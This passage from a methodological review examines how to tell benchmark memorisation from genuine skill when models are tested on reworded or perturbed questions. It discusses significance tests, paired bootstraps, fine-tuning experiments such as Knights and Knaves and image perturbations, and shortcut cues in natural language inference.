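(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*).

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The formula excludes questions with the same result on both versions. The percentages for o1 correspond to about 433 losses and 149 gains, which give a value of about 139. Chance therefore cannot explain o1's drop in accuracy, but changes in how it selected options might.

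Cohen-Inger and colleagues built this test into their C-BOD method, which rewords a benchmark and flags a model as overfitted if significantly more of its answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku reword MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, keeping the answer options the same, and 22 of 27 open-weight models had a noticeable drop in accuracy.

The drops were small, averaging 2.15% over all the models and 2.75% over those with significant changes. The paper's abstract gives only the higher figure. With so many questions, a drop of just over half a percentage point would be statistically significant if a tenth of the questions changed between right and wrong.

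A significant result also does not show why a model did worse on the reworded questions. C-BOD labels such a model "overfit", which is justified only if the rewording left the questions equally clear and difficult. Cohen-Inger and colleagues used software, another language model and human audits to check that the rewordings kept their meaning, and corrected the 1–2% that the language model had flagged. These checks make a change in meaning less likely, but a question can keep its meaning and still become harder to read.

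The researchers also intended to compare weaker and stronger rewording. For the stronger version, they used DeepSeek with a setting that makes its output more varied. But DeepSeek's questions were closer to the originals than Claude's on the researchers' similarity measure, and the average drop was slightly smaller, at 1.87%. Because both the rewriter and the setting changed, these results do not show how the strength of rewording affects accuracy.

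### Testing the difference between two drops

McNemar's test applies to one model's accuracy drop. A claim about fine-tuning requires testing the difference between two models' drops, and running McNemar's test on each model separately does not test that difference.

For example, suppose researchers test two models on 200 question pairs. The base model loses 35 questions and gains 15, so its accuracy falls by 10 points. The fine-tuned model loses 25 and gains 15, a fall of 5 points. McNemar's statistic is 8 for the base model, which is significant, and 2.5 for the fine-tuned model, which is not. These results don't establish that fine-tuning made the model more robust. If the changes in the two models are unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two drops runs from about −4 to 14 points, which includes zero.

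The running example has the same problem at this sample size. Suppose the base model's 20-point drop comes from 55 losses and 15 gains, and the fine-tuned model's 15-point drop comes from 40 losses and 10 gains. Both drops are highly significant, but the difference between them is uncertain.

To calculate that uncertainty, give each model a value of 1 for a lost question, −1 for a gained one and 0 for no change. The average of these values is the drop. Their variance is the share of questions that changed minus the square of the drop:

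- Base model: 0.35 − 0.20² = 0.31
- Fine-tuned model: 0.25 − 0.15² = 0.2275

If the two models' changes are unrelated, the variances add up to 0.5375. Dividing that sum by the 200 questions and taking the square root gives a standard error of 5.2 points. The 95% confidence interval is the 5-point difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −5 to 15 points.

In practice the changes are probably related, since a badly worded revision may cause both models to fail. A paired bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, takes this into account:

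1. Draw 200 questions at random from the 200 in the test, allowing repeats.
2. For each question drawn, keep all four results together: both models on both versions.
3. Calculate both drops and subtract the fine-tuned model's from the base model's.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The same procedure works for retention, the error ratio and the log-odds. If several revised questions come from one original, the resampling should keep them together, because they are not independent.

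The variance also shows how many questions a study needs. Researchers often aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. The required number is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ (difference of drops)².

For the running example, this is 7.84 × 0.5375 ÷ 0.05², or about 1,690 questions. If the two models' changes had a correlation of 0.3, about 1,190 would be enough. Detecting a 2-point difference with the original variance would take more than 10,000 questions.

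Many revised sets are much smaller than this. *MATH-Perturb* has 279 problems, which would give a margin of error of almost 9 points either way in the running example. A set that small can reveal a large drop in one model, but usually not a difference of a few points between a base model and its fine-tuned version.

### When losses and gains cancel

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model may solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) therefore measure each question's solve probability, the chance that one attempt gives the right answer. They estimate it from repeated attempts, for example 50 per question on GSM8K.

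Hou and colleagues study how to suppress memorised answers in a contaminated model so that it performs like a clean one. Researchers usually check whether this has worked by comparing the two models' average accuracy, but the paper shows that the averages can match even if the method has failed on every question. For example, if the method leaves the probability of solving a question 20 percentage points too low on half the questions and 20 points too high on the other half, the average difference is zero.

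The same reasoning applies to original and revised questions. For each question, subtract the solve probability on the revised version from that on the original. Let *L* be the total of all the losses divided by the number of questions, and *G* the total of all the gains divided by the same number. Then:

- accuracy drop = *L* − *G*
- average absolute change = *L* + *G*

The drop is zero whenever losses and gains are equal. The average absolute change is zero only if no question changed.

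A fine-tuned model can have memorised half the original questions and still show no accuracy drop. For example, its solve probability might fall from 90% to 60% on the memorised questions after the revision, while clearer wording raises it from 60% to 90% on the rest. The model would score 75% on both sets, even though its solve probability moved by 30 points on every question. In *MATH-Perturb*, the 24 problems that o1-mini gained and the 24 it lost cancelled out in the same way.

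Reporting *L* and *G* separately avoids this problem but creates another, because random variation looks like change. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each version of every question, and answers each version once, about half the questions will appear to change. Even with 50 attempts at each version, the measured accuracy on a question would differ between versions by about 8 percentage points on average. Researchers can estimate this random variation by running the original questions twice and comparing the results.

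Hou and colleagues also found that a plain average over questions can be misleading when the clean model is weak. Their clean Llama-2 model failed every time on nearly a quarter of the GSM8K questions, so a method that made the contaminated model fail everything would match it perfectly on those questions. They therefore group questions by how likely the clean model is to solve them, average within each group, and then average the groups.

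In a test of fine-tuning, grouping questions by how likely the base model is to solve the original versions would show which questions contribute to each model's accuracy drop. A question whose original version the base model never solves can add to the fine-tuned model's drop but not to the base model's. The grouping needs separate attempts from those used to calculate the drop. Otherwise, the group with the best original results would include some lucky successes, and its accuracy would tend to fall even if the revision had no effect.

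### Requiring every variant to be right

Some tests include several variants of each question and give credit only if the model solves all of them. This lowers scores even if the variants are no harder than the original. A model with an independent 90% chance of solving each of five variants has about a 59% chance of solving all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Comparing that 59% with its 90% accuracy on single questions would suggest a large drop, even though its accuracy on individual questions hasn't changed.

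Yao and colleagues recommend this all-or-nothing score, which they call "strict", over a "loose" score that averages accuracy across the variants. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning teaches models to reason, since earlier work had found that models improve on mathematics benchmarks even with random or inverted rewards. Each of their templates produces up to five variants. One template asks for the area defined by ||*x*| − *a*| + ||*y*| − *a*| ≤ *a*, where the original problem has 1 in place of *a*.

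On AMC23, the models with 7 billion parameters scored as follows. All except the base model, Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, had reinforcement learning.

| Model | Original | Loose score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B (base) | 36.9% | 22.7% | 2.0% |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 58.3% | 49.9% | 28.9% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | 61.4% | 52.2% | 33.6% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6% | 54.4% | 36.8% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9% | 72.0% | 57.0% |
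| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6% | 75.8% | 54.9% |

The abstract of *VAR-MATH* reports an average decline of 47.9% on AMC23 for models trained by reinforcement learning. That figure is the average relative drop in strict score for all six models in the table, including the base model, whose score fell by 94.5%. The average drop for the five trained models alone is 38.5%.

The loose scores are a fairer comparison with the original scores because both are averages over single questions. The base model's loose score was 14.2 points below its original score, while the five trained models lost between 1.9 and 11.2 points. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B lost only 1.9 points on the loose score but 16.9 on the strict one, so most of its apparent decline comes from having to solve every variant. Yao and colleagues conclude that some reinforcement learning methods rely on superficial patterns and do not generalise beyond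 particular numbers. However, a smaller drop is usually taken as a sign of robustness, so the loose scores would suggest that the trained models are more robust than the base model.

The strict score does give some information about consistency. If Skywork-OR1-Math-7B had the same independent 72% chance of solving every variant, it would solve all five only 19% of the time, but its strict score was 57%. It probably solved some templates almost every time and others almost never. Templates with fewer than five variants would also raise the score. Kim, Gu and colleagues report a related pattern in school mathematics problems with changeable numbers, where capable models failed systematically rather than randomly.

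A fair test of the strict score would give each model each original problem as many times as there are variants and require a right answer every time. For the base model, five attempts would give a score between 0.7% (if it had the same chance on every problem) and 36.9% (if it always solved some problems and never solved the others). Its strict score of 2.0% lies within that range, so that score alone does not show that changing the numbers lowered the model's accuracy.

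In *VAR-MATH*, Yao and colleagues calculate standard deviations with a bootstrap that resamples each model's answers to a fixed set of problems, but not the problems themselves. The standard deviations therefore show how much a score would vary if the model tried the same problems again, but not whether the small difference between Qwen2.5-32B's 6.0-point drop and DAPO-Qwen-32B's 6.6-point drop would also appear on other competition problems.

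## Experiments in which models were made to memorise

People other than a model's developer rarely know which benchmark questions it was trained on, so they can't check whether a drop in accuracy is due to memorisation. Some researchers therefore deliberately train a model on chosen questions until it can answer them from memory, then revise the questions and see whether its accuracy falls.

### Knights and Knaves

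*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used puzzles set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver has to work out who is which. In one two-person puzzle, Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight. The table shows what Oliver says in the original puzzle and in two revisions.

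| Version | Oliver's statement | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave | Oliver is a knight, Jacob is a knave |
| One detail changed | Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knight | Both are knights |
| Whole statement replaced | If Oliver is a knight, then Jacob is a knight | Both are knights |

Jacob's statement implies that Oliver is a knight. If Jacob is a knight, the statement is true, so Oliver is a knight too. If Jacob is a knave, the statement is false, so the two men differ and Oliver is again a knight. Oliver's own statement is therefore true, and Jacob's type follows from it. The same reasoning solves all three versions, but a model that has memorised the original answer will call Jacob a knave every time and be wrong in both revisions.

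A program generates each puzzle by drawing a random statement for each person. Some statements call someone a knight, who tells the truth, or a knave, who lies. Others combine such claims with words like "and", "or" and "if". A second program tries every combination of knights and knaves, and keeps the puzzle only if exactly one combination fits the statements.

To revise a puzzle, the software replaces one person's statement, or a single claim within it, until the puzzle has exactly one solution, different from the original. This gives every revision a reliable answer key without the hand-checking that *MATH-Perturb* needed. Xie and colleagues also changed the wording in four ways: using unusual names, using other pairs of roles such as saints and sinners, reordering the statements, and swapping the roles so that knaves tell the truth and knights lie.

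The dataset has 1,000 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles for most sizes from two to eight people. There are only enough two-person puzzles for 200 training examples, but about 10²⁴ eight-person puzzles are possible, so a newly generated one is almost certain to be new to any model.

The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini for each puzzle size. They trained some copies on only puzzles and answers, and others on worked reasoning as well. Llama3-8B made 50 passes through its training puzzles, and GPT-4o-mini, which cost more to train, made five. GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all of its training puzzles at some of the easier sizes.

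A model gets credit only if it identifies every person correctly. Guessing would solve one in four two-person puzzles but only one in 256 eight-person puzzles. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini solved 63% of two-person test puzzles, 42% of three-person puzzles and 1% of eight-person puzzles.

### The memorisation score

To measure memorisation, Xie and colleagues combine a model's accuracy with its consistency ratio, which is the share of the puzzles it solved that it can still solve after a revision:

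memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The table applies the formula to an invented model at two points in its training. It attempts 100 training puzzles each time.

| | Originals solved | Also solved after revision | Consistency ratio | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 20 | 4 | 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| Late in training | 90 | 36 | 36 ÷ 90 = 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |

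The score is the share of puzzles that the model solves in the original version but not in the revised one. For o1 on FailureSensorIQ, it would be 0.162, compared with an accuracy drop of 10.6 points. The score leaves out questions solved only after revision, so gains cannot offset losses as they can in the accuracy drop.

Random variation affects the score, as it does consistent accuracy. When both versions are equally hard, independent random variation alone can produce an average score of up to 0.25. The fine-tuned models scored about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles, so such variation cannot explain their results.

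The fine-tuned models generally had higher accuracy and higher memorisation scores on training puzzles than on test puzzles. For puzzles with five or eight people, the models were more likely to solve the revised version of a puzzle they had already solved if it came from the test set. For puzzles with three people, this likelihood was about the same for both sets.

Xie and colleagues also report some memorisation in leading models that they had not fine-tuned. This is harder to accept, because the puzzles were newly generated. A model that reasons unreliably would also solve some original puzzles but fail the revised versions.

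Changes to the logic produced higher memorisation scores than most changes to the wording. This fits the earlier expectation that a model may recognise a reworded question and still recall the right answer. Swapping the roles was an exception, with accuracy falling almost to zero and Llama3-8B's memorisation score reaching about 0.8. The researchers suspect the models kept assuming knights are truthful. Because that would be a general association with the word "knight" rather than a memory of any particular puzzle, the researchers treat these results as a side comparison.

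### Skill grew along with memorisation

Accuracy on the unseen test puzzles rose during training, even for models that saw only answers. On the training puzzles, the memorisation score rose too, but after revision the models failed a shrinking share of the puzzles they had solved. The invented model in the table shows how both can happen. Its memorisation score more than triples, while the number of puzzles it solves in both versions rises from 4 to 36. The growing gap between its accuracy on original and revised puzzles doesn't show that improvement.

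Fine-tuning on puzzles of one size also usually raised accuracy on other sizes, with the largest gains on puzzles of up to six people. In a larger experiment, Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles. It then solved 52% of unseen eight-person puzzles, having solved almost none before. Llama3-8B reached 87% on three-person puzzles after the same kind of training.

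Training did not always transfer to puzzles of a different size. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with worked reasoning, GPT-4o-mini did badly on two-person puzzles because it sometimes kept listing assumptions without reaching a conclusion. Xie and colleagues also leave open whether the models learned a general method or shortcuts that solve only some puzzles.

They then tried training on wrong answers. For each puzzle, they switched a random number of people, at least one, between knight and knave. Every training answer was therefore wrong as a whole, so recalling answers could not directly improve test accuracy. Llama3-8B still improved on unseen puzzles. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all its five-person training answers were wrong, and it got worse at smaller puzzles, but it improved when no more than half of the answers were wrong.

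Xie and colleagues suggest that Llama3-8B learned from the roles that remained correct in the wrong answers. But if every number of switched roles was equally likely, a five-person answer would have two roles right and three wrong on average, so the labels would mislead the model more often than they helped. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to give a complete answer, since Llama3-8B originally solved almost no three-person puzzles, although guessing would solve one in eight. This explanation is only partial, because the prompt in the main test of wrong-answer training included a solved example that would already have shown the model what an answer looks like.

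Even without the wrong-answer results, the results on unseen puzzles show that the models learned a useful skill while they memorised. A large drop in accuracy on training puzzles is good evidence of memorisation, but the model may also have learned something else from fine-tuning.

### Heavy training and a harmless preamble

*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* compares two snapshots from one fine-tuning run of Llama-3.1-8B, taken after 3 and 10 passes through 100,000 examples from MetaMathQA, a training set built from the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks. The researchers call the later snapshot over-memorised because it still answered GSM8K test questions correctly but assigned much lower probabilities to the reference solutions than the earlier one did.

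Repeated training can have this effect because it makes one written solution more likely and every other solution less likely, including valid ones. The model can still reach the right answer by the method it tends to use.

A separate check confirmed that the later snapshot had memorised more. The researchers tried to tell training examples from unseen ones by how well the model predicted them. Given one of each, this method would identify the training example 58.5% of the time for the earlier snapshot and 72.2% for the later one.

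The researchers then added four harmless introductory phrases to the GSM8K test questions.

| Added phrase begins with | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| No added phrase | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| "First" | 76.7% | 74.7% |
| "Today" | 72.0% | 70.3% |
| "We" | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| "That's a great question" | 73.6% | 72.5% |
| Average with a phrase | 74.1% | 72.4% |

Accuracy dropped by an average of about 1.5 points for the earlier snapshot and 4.0 for the later one, so the extra training added about 2.5 points. The direction is as expected, but the effect is small. With GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, if a phrase switched a tenth of each model's answers between right and wrong, the margin of error for the difference between the two drops would be about 2.4 points for that phrase. Averaging over four phrases reduces this margin by less than half, because all four comparisons use the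 same original scores.

The researchers trained the model on material derived from GSM8K but tested it on the benchmark's separate test questions, so the extra drop probably does not come from losing access to memorised answers. Heavy training seems instead to have made the model more sensitive to unfamiliar prompts in general, which is a different problem from the memorisation that the accuracy drop is supposed to detect.

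The later snapshot also scored 2.1 points lower on average across six other benchmarks. Much of this drop came from MMLU-STEM, a set of four-option science and mathematics questions, where the score fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Guessing would score 25%, so scores this low suggest a problem with the answer format. The average loss on the other five benchmarks was about 1.2 points.

### Increasing the pressure to memorise

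Training for longer changes many things about a model besides what it memorises. *Memory Dial* tries to isolate memorisation by keeping the model, data and number of training steps fixed, and changing only the training loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce):

loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

The ordinary loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the next token in the training text. The sharpened loss first exaggerates the differences between the model's scores for possible tokens, which adds a heavy penalty whenever the right token does not score clearly higher than the others. Raising α from 0 to 1 therefore increases the pressure on the model to reproduce the training text.

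For each of five benchmarks, the researchers repeatedly included 50 questions and their answers in the training data and held out 950. Accuracy on the included questions rose with α for all six models on all five benchmarks. For OPT-13B, an older model from Meta, it rose by about 38 points on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, while accuracy on the held-out questions went from 47.8% to 47.6%. The models at α = 0 were under less pressure to memorise, but they had also trained on the 50 questions, so they don't show how a model would score without having seen those questions.

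*Memory Dial* also tested robustness on SWAG, a benchmark where a model chooses the most plausible of four endings to a description. At α = 0, accuracy was 29.5% on the original questions and 29.2% on altered versions. At α = 1, the figures were 30.9% and 29.5%. The drop grew from 0.3 to 1.4 points, but not steadily, and the paper treats the result as inconclusive.

This experiment had little chance of finding an effect. The models scored only about five points above the 25% expected from guessing on SWAG, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The published accuracies also combine the included questions with the rest. If only 50 in 1,000 were included, as on the other benchmarks, even a fall from 100% to 25% on those 50 would lower overall accuracy by less than four points.

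It is also unclear whether α increased memorisation on SWAG. The paper's evidence is that the model became almost as good at predicting unseen questions as included ones. But memorising the included questions should widen the gap between the two, as it does in the paper's main loss figures, where the loss fell from 2.41 to 1.74 on included examples and only from 2.58 to 2.56 on unseen ones. The SWAG result is therefore weak evidence on whether memorisation makes a model less robust.

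### Changing an image to change the answer

In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B on benchmark test questions for one to three passes. They then changed the images but kept the questions and answer options the same.

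For example, one original image shows a road sign with a speed limit of 35. In the revised image the limit is 45, so a different option is correct. To make each revised image, the researchers picked a new answer at random and had GPT-4o describe a matching scene, which an image generator then drew, following the outlines of the original. People removed any image that did not clearly support one answer. On MMStar, a benchmark designed so that every question requires the image, 495 of 1,500 questions remained.

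| Model | Passes through the test questions | Original images | Changed images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 0 | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 points |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 1 | 41.8% | 33.3% | −8.5 points |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 3 | 50.7% | 37.0% | −13.7 points |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0 | 62.0% | 78.2% | +16.2 points |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1 | 89.9% | 60.4% | −29.5 points |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3 | 99.0% | 56.0% | −43.0 points |

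The clean models improved because the changed images were easier. The generator often made the important detail, such as a distant traffic sign, larger or clearer. Greater difficulty therefore cannot explain why the contaminated models did worse.

Contamination also lowered accuracy on the changed images. The contaminated Qwen2-VL-7B scored 56% on them, but would have scored about 78% if contamination had only added correct answers on the original images. The question and options were the same as in training, so the model could easily have recalled the old answer and ignored the new image. Fine-tuning may also have damaged its general ability to read images. Overall accuracy can't separate these two explanations, but counting how often the models repeated the old answer would help.

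Park and colleagues repeated the test with pairs of real photographs from a benchmark called NaturalBench. They trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on one photograph from each pair and tested it on the other. The clean model scored about 66% on both sets, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one with generated images. After three passes over the training photographs, the contaminated model scored 98.6% on them and 53.1% on the others.

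The researchers flag a model as contaminated whenever it scores lower on the changed images, without comparing it with a clean model. This rule can wrongly flag a clean model if the revised questions are harder than the originals, and it can miss contamination if they are easier. A contaminated version of Qwen2-VL-7B that gained 2 points would pass, although the clean version gained 16.

The effect was much weaker when the test questions made up a small part of the training data. Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA, another image benchmark, into about 665,000 training examples and trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on the mixture once. Its accuracy fell from 51.8% on the original images to 50.0% on the changed ones, while the clean model's rose from 52.1% to 56.4%. The researchers count this as a successful detection. But the 1.8-point fall was eight questions out of 440, which could easily be chance.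 The contaminated model also did no better than the clean one on the original images, so the leak had not inflated its score.

### Facts that models can recall but not use

In the image experiment, a recalled answer was wrong for the revised question. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested a case where the memorised information was still correct and useful. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, they fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on facts from biomedical and academic databases, then asked the models questions that combined those facts.

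A model learned from one set of training questions that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The new question asked which drug targets proteins expressed in embryos. To answer it, the model had to first recall IGFBP3 and then find the drug that targets it. Before fine-tuning, the models could answer at most about 6% of the training questions.

After training on 1,000 facts, the models recalled between 97% and almost 100% of them, but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that linked two facts in a chain. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, recalled 99.6% of the biomedical facts but correctly answered 12.4% of the chained questions.

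The models did much better, at 77% to 98%, on questions that asked what two things had in common. One such question asked which protein carries both drugs in a pair. The answer was ALB, which training questions had already named as a carrier for each drug separately. A model could therefore answer correctly by recalling what it had learned about either drug, without combining the two facts.

The models often learned to recall facts well before they could use them. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B on only the facts needed for one question at a time. The model memorised the facts in about 11 passes. By pass 30 it could answer 32% of the chained questions, and the ones it learned to answer reliably took about six passes longer than the facts. A fine-tuned model tested soon after memorising its data may therefore look less capable than it would after further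 training.

Some failures occurred even though the facts were available to the model. Asking Qwen-2.5-7B to write out two reasoning steps raised its accuracy on chained questions from 12.4% to 39.0%. The researchers also copied the model's internal representation of the starting item, such as "embryo", from one layer to another. For 50.4% of the questions, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

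The 50.4% is an upper limit, since the researchers tried every pair of layers and counted a question as solved if any pair worked. Copying in the representation of an unrelated item gave 19.4%, but that control had fewer chances to succeed because it used only matching layers. Even so, this result and the effect of written reasoning suggest that the model could have produced some of the missing answers.

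Besides memorisation and the gaps in knowledge that Djiré and colleagues mention, accuracy can therefore also fall because a model has the knowledge it needs but fails to combine it. The chained questions are also harder than the training questions because they require two steps instead of one, so the gap between 99.6% and 12.4% does not measure memorisation alone.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Were the tested questions in the training data? | What changed | Main result |
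|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | Yes, with unseen puzzles for comparison | The logic and the answer | About half of the eight-person training puzzles solved only in their original form |
| Over-memorisation | No, but similar ones were | A harmless phrase added | Drop of 4.0 points, against 1.5 with less training |
| Memory Dial on SWAG | Probably only a small share | Altered input | Drop of 0 to 1.4 points |
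| Changed images on MMStar | Yes | The image and the answer | Drop of 7 to 43 points |
| Injected facts | Only the separate facts | Two facts combined in a chain | At least 97% recalled, 5% to 18% of chained questions answered |

The largest drops came from testing models on revised versions of questions that were in their training data. A model can lose an answer it stored for an exact question only in this kind of test. The over-memorisation study used only unseen questions, and the SWAG test probably contained few trained ones, so neither could show much of this loss. Both are better tests of whether memorisation makes a model fragile in general. So far, one has found a slight effect, and the other's result is unclear.

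The drop in accuracy also depends on how many times a model is trained on the test questions. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, its accuracy drop grew from 7 points after one pass to 32 after three. Llama3-8B was trained on its puzzles 50 times. Developers are unlikely to repeat leaked test questions that often by accident, so these experiments probably overstate how easy an ordinary leak is to detect. The RealWorldQA mixture, with a single pass and a drop of 1.8 points, may be closer to an ordinary leak.

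A heavily contaminated model may show no drop if its memorised answers are still correct after the revision. Park and colleagues tried a second revision on the same LLaVA-v1.5-7B models, replacing the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions. The right answer stayed the same, and the new wrong options were easy to rule out. The model trained for three passes on the test questions had lost 13.7 points on the changed images, but it gained 12.1 points on this version. The clean model gained 34.1 points, so the contamination was visible only when the two models were compared.

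Memorising also affected unfamiliar questions differently between experiments. The same kind of reasoning solves all Knights and Knaves puzzles, so practice on one can help with another. The biomedical facts share no such method, and the models never practised linking them. Whether a model learns a skill while memorising its fine-tuning examples therefore depends partly on whether those examples share something it can learn.

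Before relying on a revised benchmark, researchers can check whether it detects memorisation by making a model memorise the original questions. They would fine-tune a copy of the base model on those questions, then test it on both versions of the benchmark. If the copy's accuracy drops no more than the base model's, a small drop in the model being studied is not evidence that it hasn't memorised the questions.

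## Small drops caused by shortcuts or by practice with the test format

A fine-tuned model can lose little accuracy on revised questions even if it has neither memorised the originals nor learned the skill the benchmark is meant to test. In the earlier question about the train, a model that always picks the largest option is right on both versions, because the correct answer is still the largest option after the revision. Fine-tuning may also have given the model practice with the answer format, or with the kind of change the revision makes, which the base model has not had.

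### Cues in the answer options

Many revisions of multiple-choice questions leave the options unchanged. Cohen-Inger and colleagues, for instance, reworded MMLU questions but kept their options, so any clue in the options remained.

The answer options alone can give strong clues to the correct answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on the options without the questions, reached significant accuracy on unseen items from popular benchmarks. DeBERTa, a much smaller model, did about as well on MMLU and two other benchmarks, but learned nothing from benchmarks with ten options.

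Some models find these clues without special training. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) took 400 Ukrainian legal questions that had passed a screening step and gave models only the four answer options, without the questions themselves. Across five phrasings of the instruction, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored at least 31% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at least 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. A third model scored at about chance.

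A clue like this can shrink the accuracy drop by itself. Suppose the base model in the running example learns only this clue from fine-tuning, and the clue lets it correctly answer 40% of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. Its score rises from 70% to 82% on the original set and from 50% to 70% on the revised one, so its drop shrinks from 20 points to 12.

### Sentence pairs without their nouns

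*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested whether models keep their accuracy on altered questions through memory or through shortcuts. It mainly used natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither.

Their main revision deletes every word of one class, such as all the nouns. A model that still answers correctly is probably not relying on the full meaning, because in earlier work people found many of the sentence pairs hard or impossible to label after such deletions. High accuracy is therefore a warning here, rather than the good sign it would be on ordinary revised questions.

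The researchers compared MNLI with ANLI. The people who wrote MNLI's hypotheses often used words such as "not" in contradictions, so a classifier can predict many labels without seeing the premise. ANLI's writers had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models over three rounds, which left fewer such cues.

The table shows how much of its above-chance accuracy each model keeps when the nouns are removed. RoBERTa is an encoder, a smaller model that researchers fine-tune to choose a label. The others are large language models with no fine-tuning for this test. Most of their figures correct for a tendency to favour one label when words are missing.

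| Model | Retention on MNLI | Retention on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |

Every model that answers directly kept much more of its accuracy on MNLI than on the other benchmark. Size made little difference on MNLI, since the two OLMo models had almost the same retention. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, was the only model with similar retention on both benchmarks, but it answered only 400 items per task.

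### Checking for memorisation

MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have recognised its items even without the nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways.

They first hid one word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. When the word appeared nowhere else in the item, the model recovered it in 29% of MNLI items and 27% to 34% of ANLI items, depending on the round.

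Next, they measured the probability that models gave to the least expected words in each item, which tends to be higher for text from the training data. For OLMo 3 32B, this probability was highest on the first two rounds of ANLI, probably because their premises come from Wikipedia.

Finally, they searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found the premises of 72% of first-round ANLI items but 21% of MNLI items, and at most about 4% of the long hypotheses in either benchmark.

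None of these indicators suggests that the models knew MNLI better than ANLI. The researchers also compared two groups of items, those whose premises they had found and the rest. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, and these went in both directions. Chance alone would produce about 4.

This is fairly weak evidence against memorisation. A premise appears in the training data without its label, and the researchers found too few hypotheses to compare them separately. OLMo's training data is also only a rough guide to what Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer were trained on.

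### Why removing function words matters

To test for shortcuts, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It was right on 54% of MNLI items, against 33% for guessing, and on 42% to 43% of ANLI items. They called the items it got right "easy", because these probably contain a cue, and the others "hard".

An invented example shows how each deletion affects the cue:

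| Version | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The committee approved the budget on Friday. | The committee did not approve the budget. |
| Nouns removed | The approved the on. | The did not approve the. |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | committee approved budget Friday | committee did approve budget |

The first revision removes nouns, so the sentences no longer have a subject, but "not" still suggests a contradiction. The second keeps only nouns and verbs, which makes the subject clear but removes the cue, because "not" and "no" are function words (small grammatical words).

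On MNLI, OLMo 3 32B's accuracy fell 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones when the nouns were missing, and 18.1 points less when the whole premise was missing. When only nouns and verbs remained, its accuracy fell more on the easy items. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same reversal, and across the three models the drop was 2.3 to 4.4 points larger on easy items.

The models' advantage on easy items disappeared once the words carrying the cue were gone, which points to a shortcut. If the advantage came from memorisation, or from those items being easier to understand, it should not depend so closely on which words remain.

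The reversal alone would not show that the models used a shortcut, because "not" is also part of the meaning. In the example, deleting it makes a contradiction look like an implication, which would mislead a careful reader too. But without the premise, a careful reader could not use "not" to judge a contradiction, and the models still did much better on easy items.

Results for the four models with public weights add to this evidence. Restoring adverbs to text that had only nouns and verbs raised retention by 19 to 24 points on MNLI but by only 1 to 5 points on ANLI. Standard part-of-speech taggers count "not" and "never" as adverbs.

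Some models did not follow the pattern on MNLI. When the nouns were missing, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no clear difference. These models may use other cues, or they may have memorised some of MNLI.

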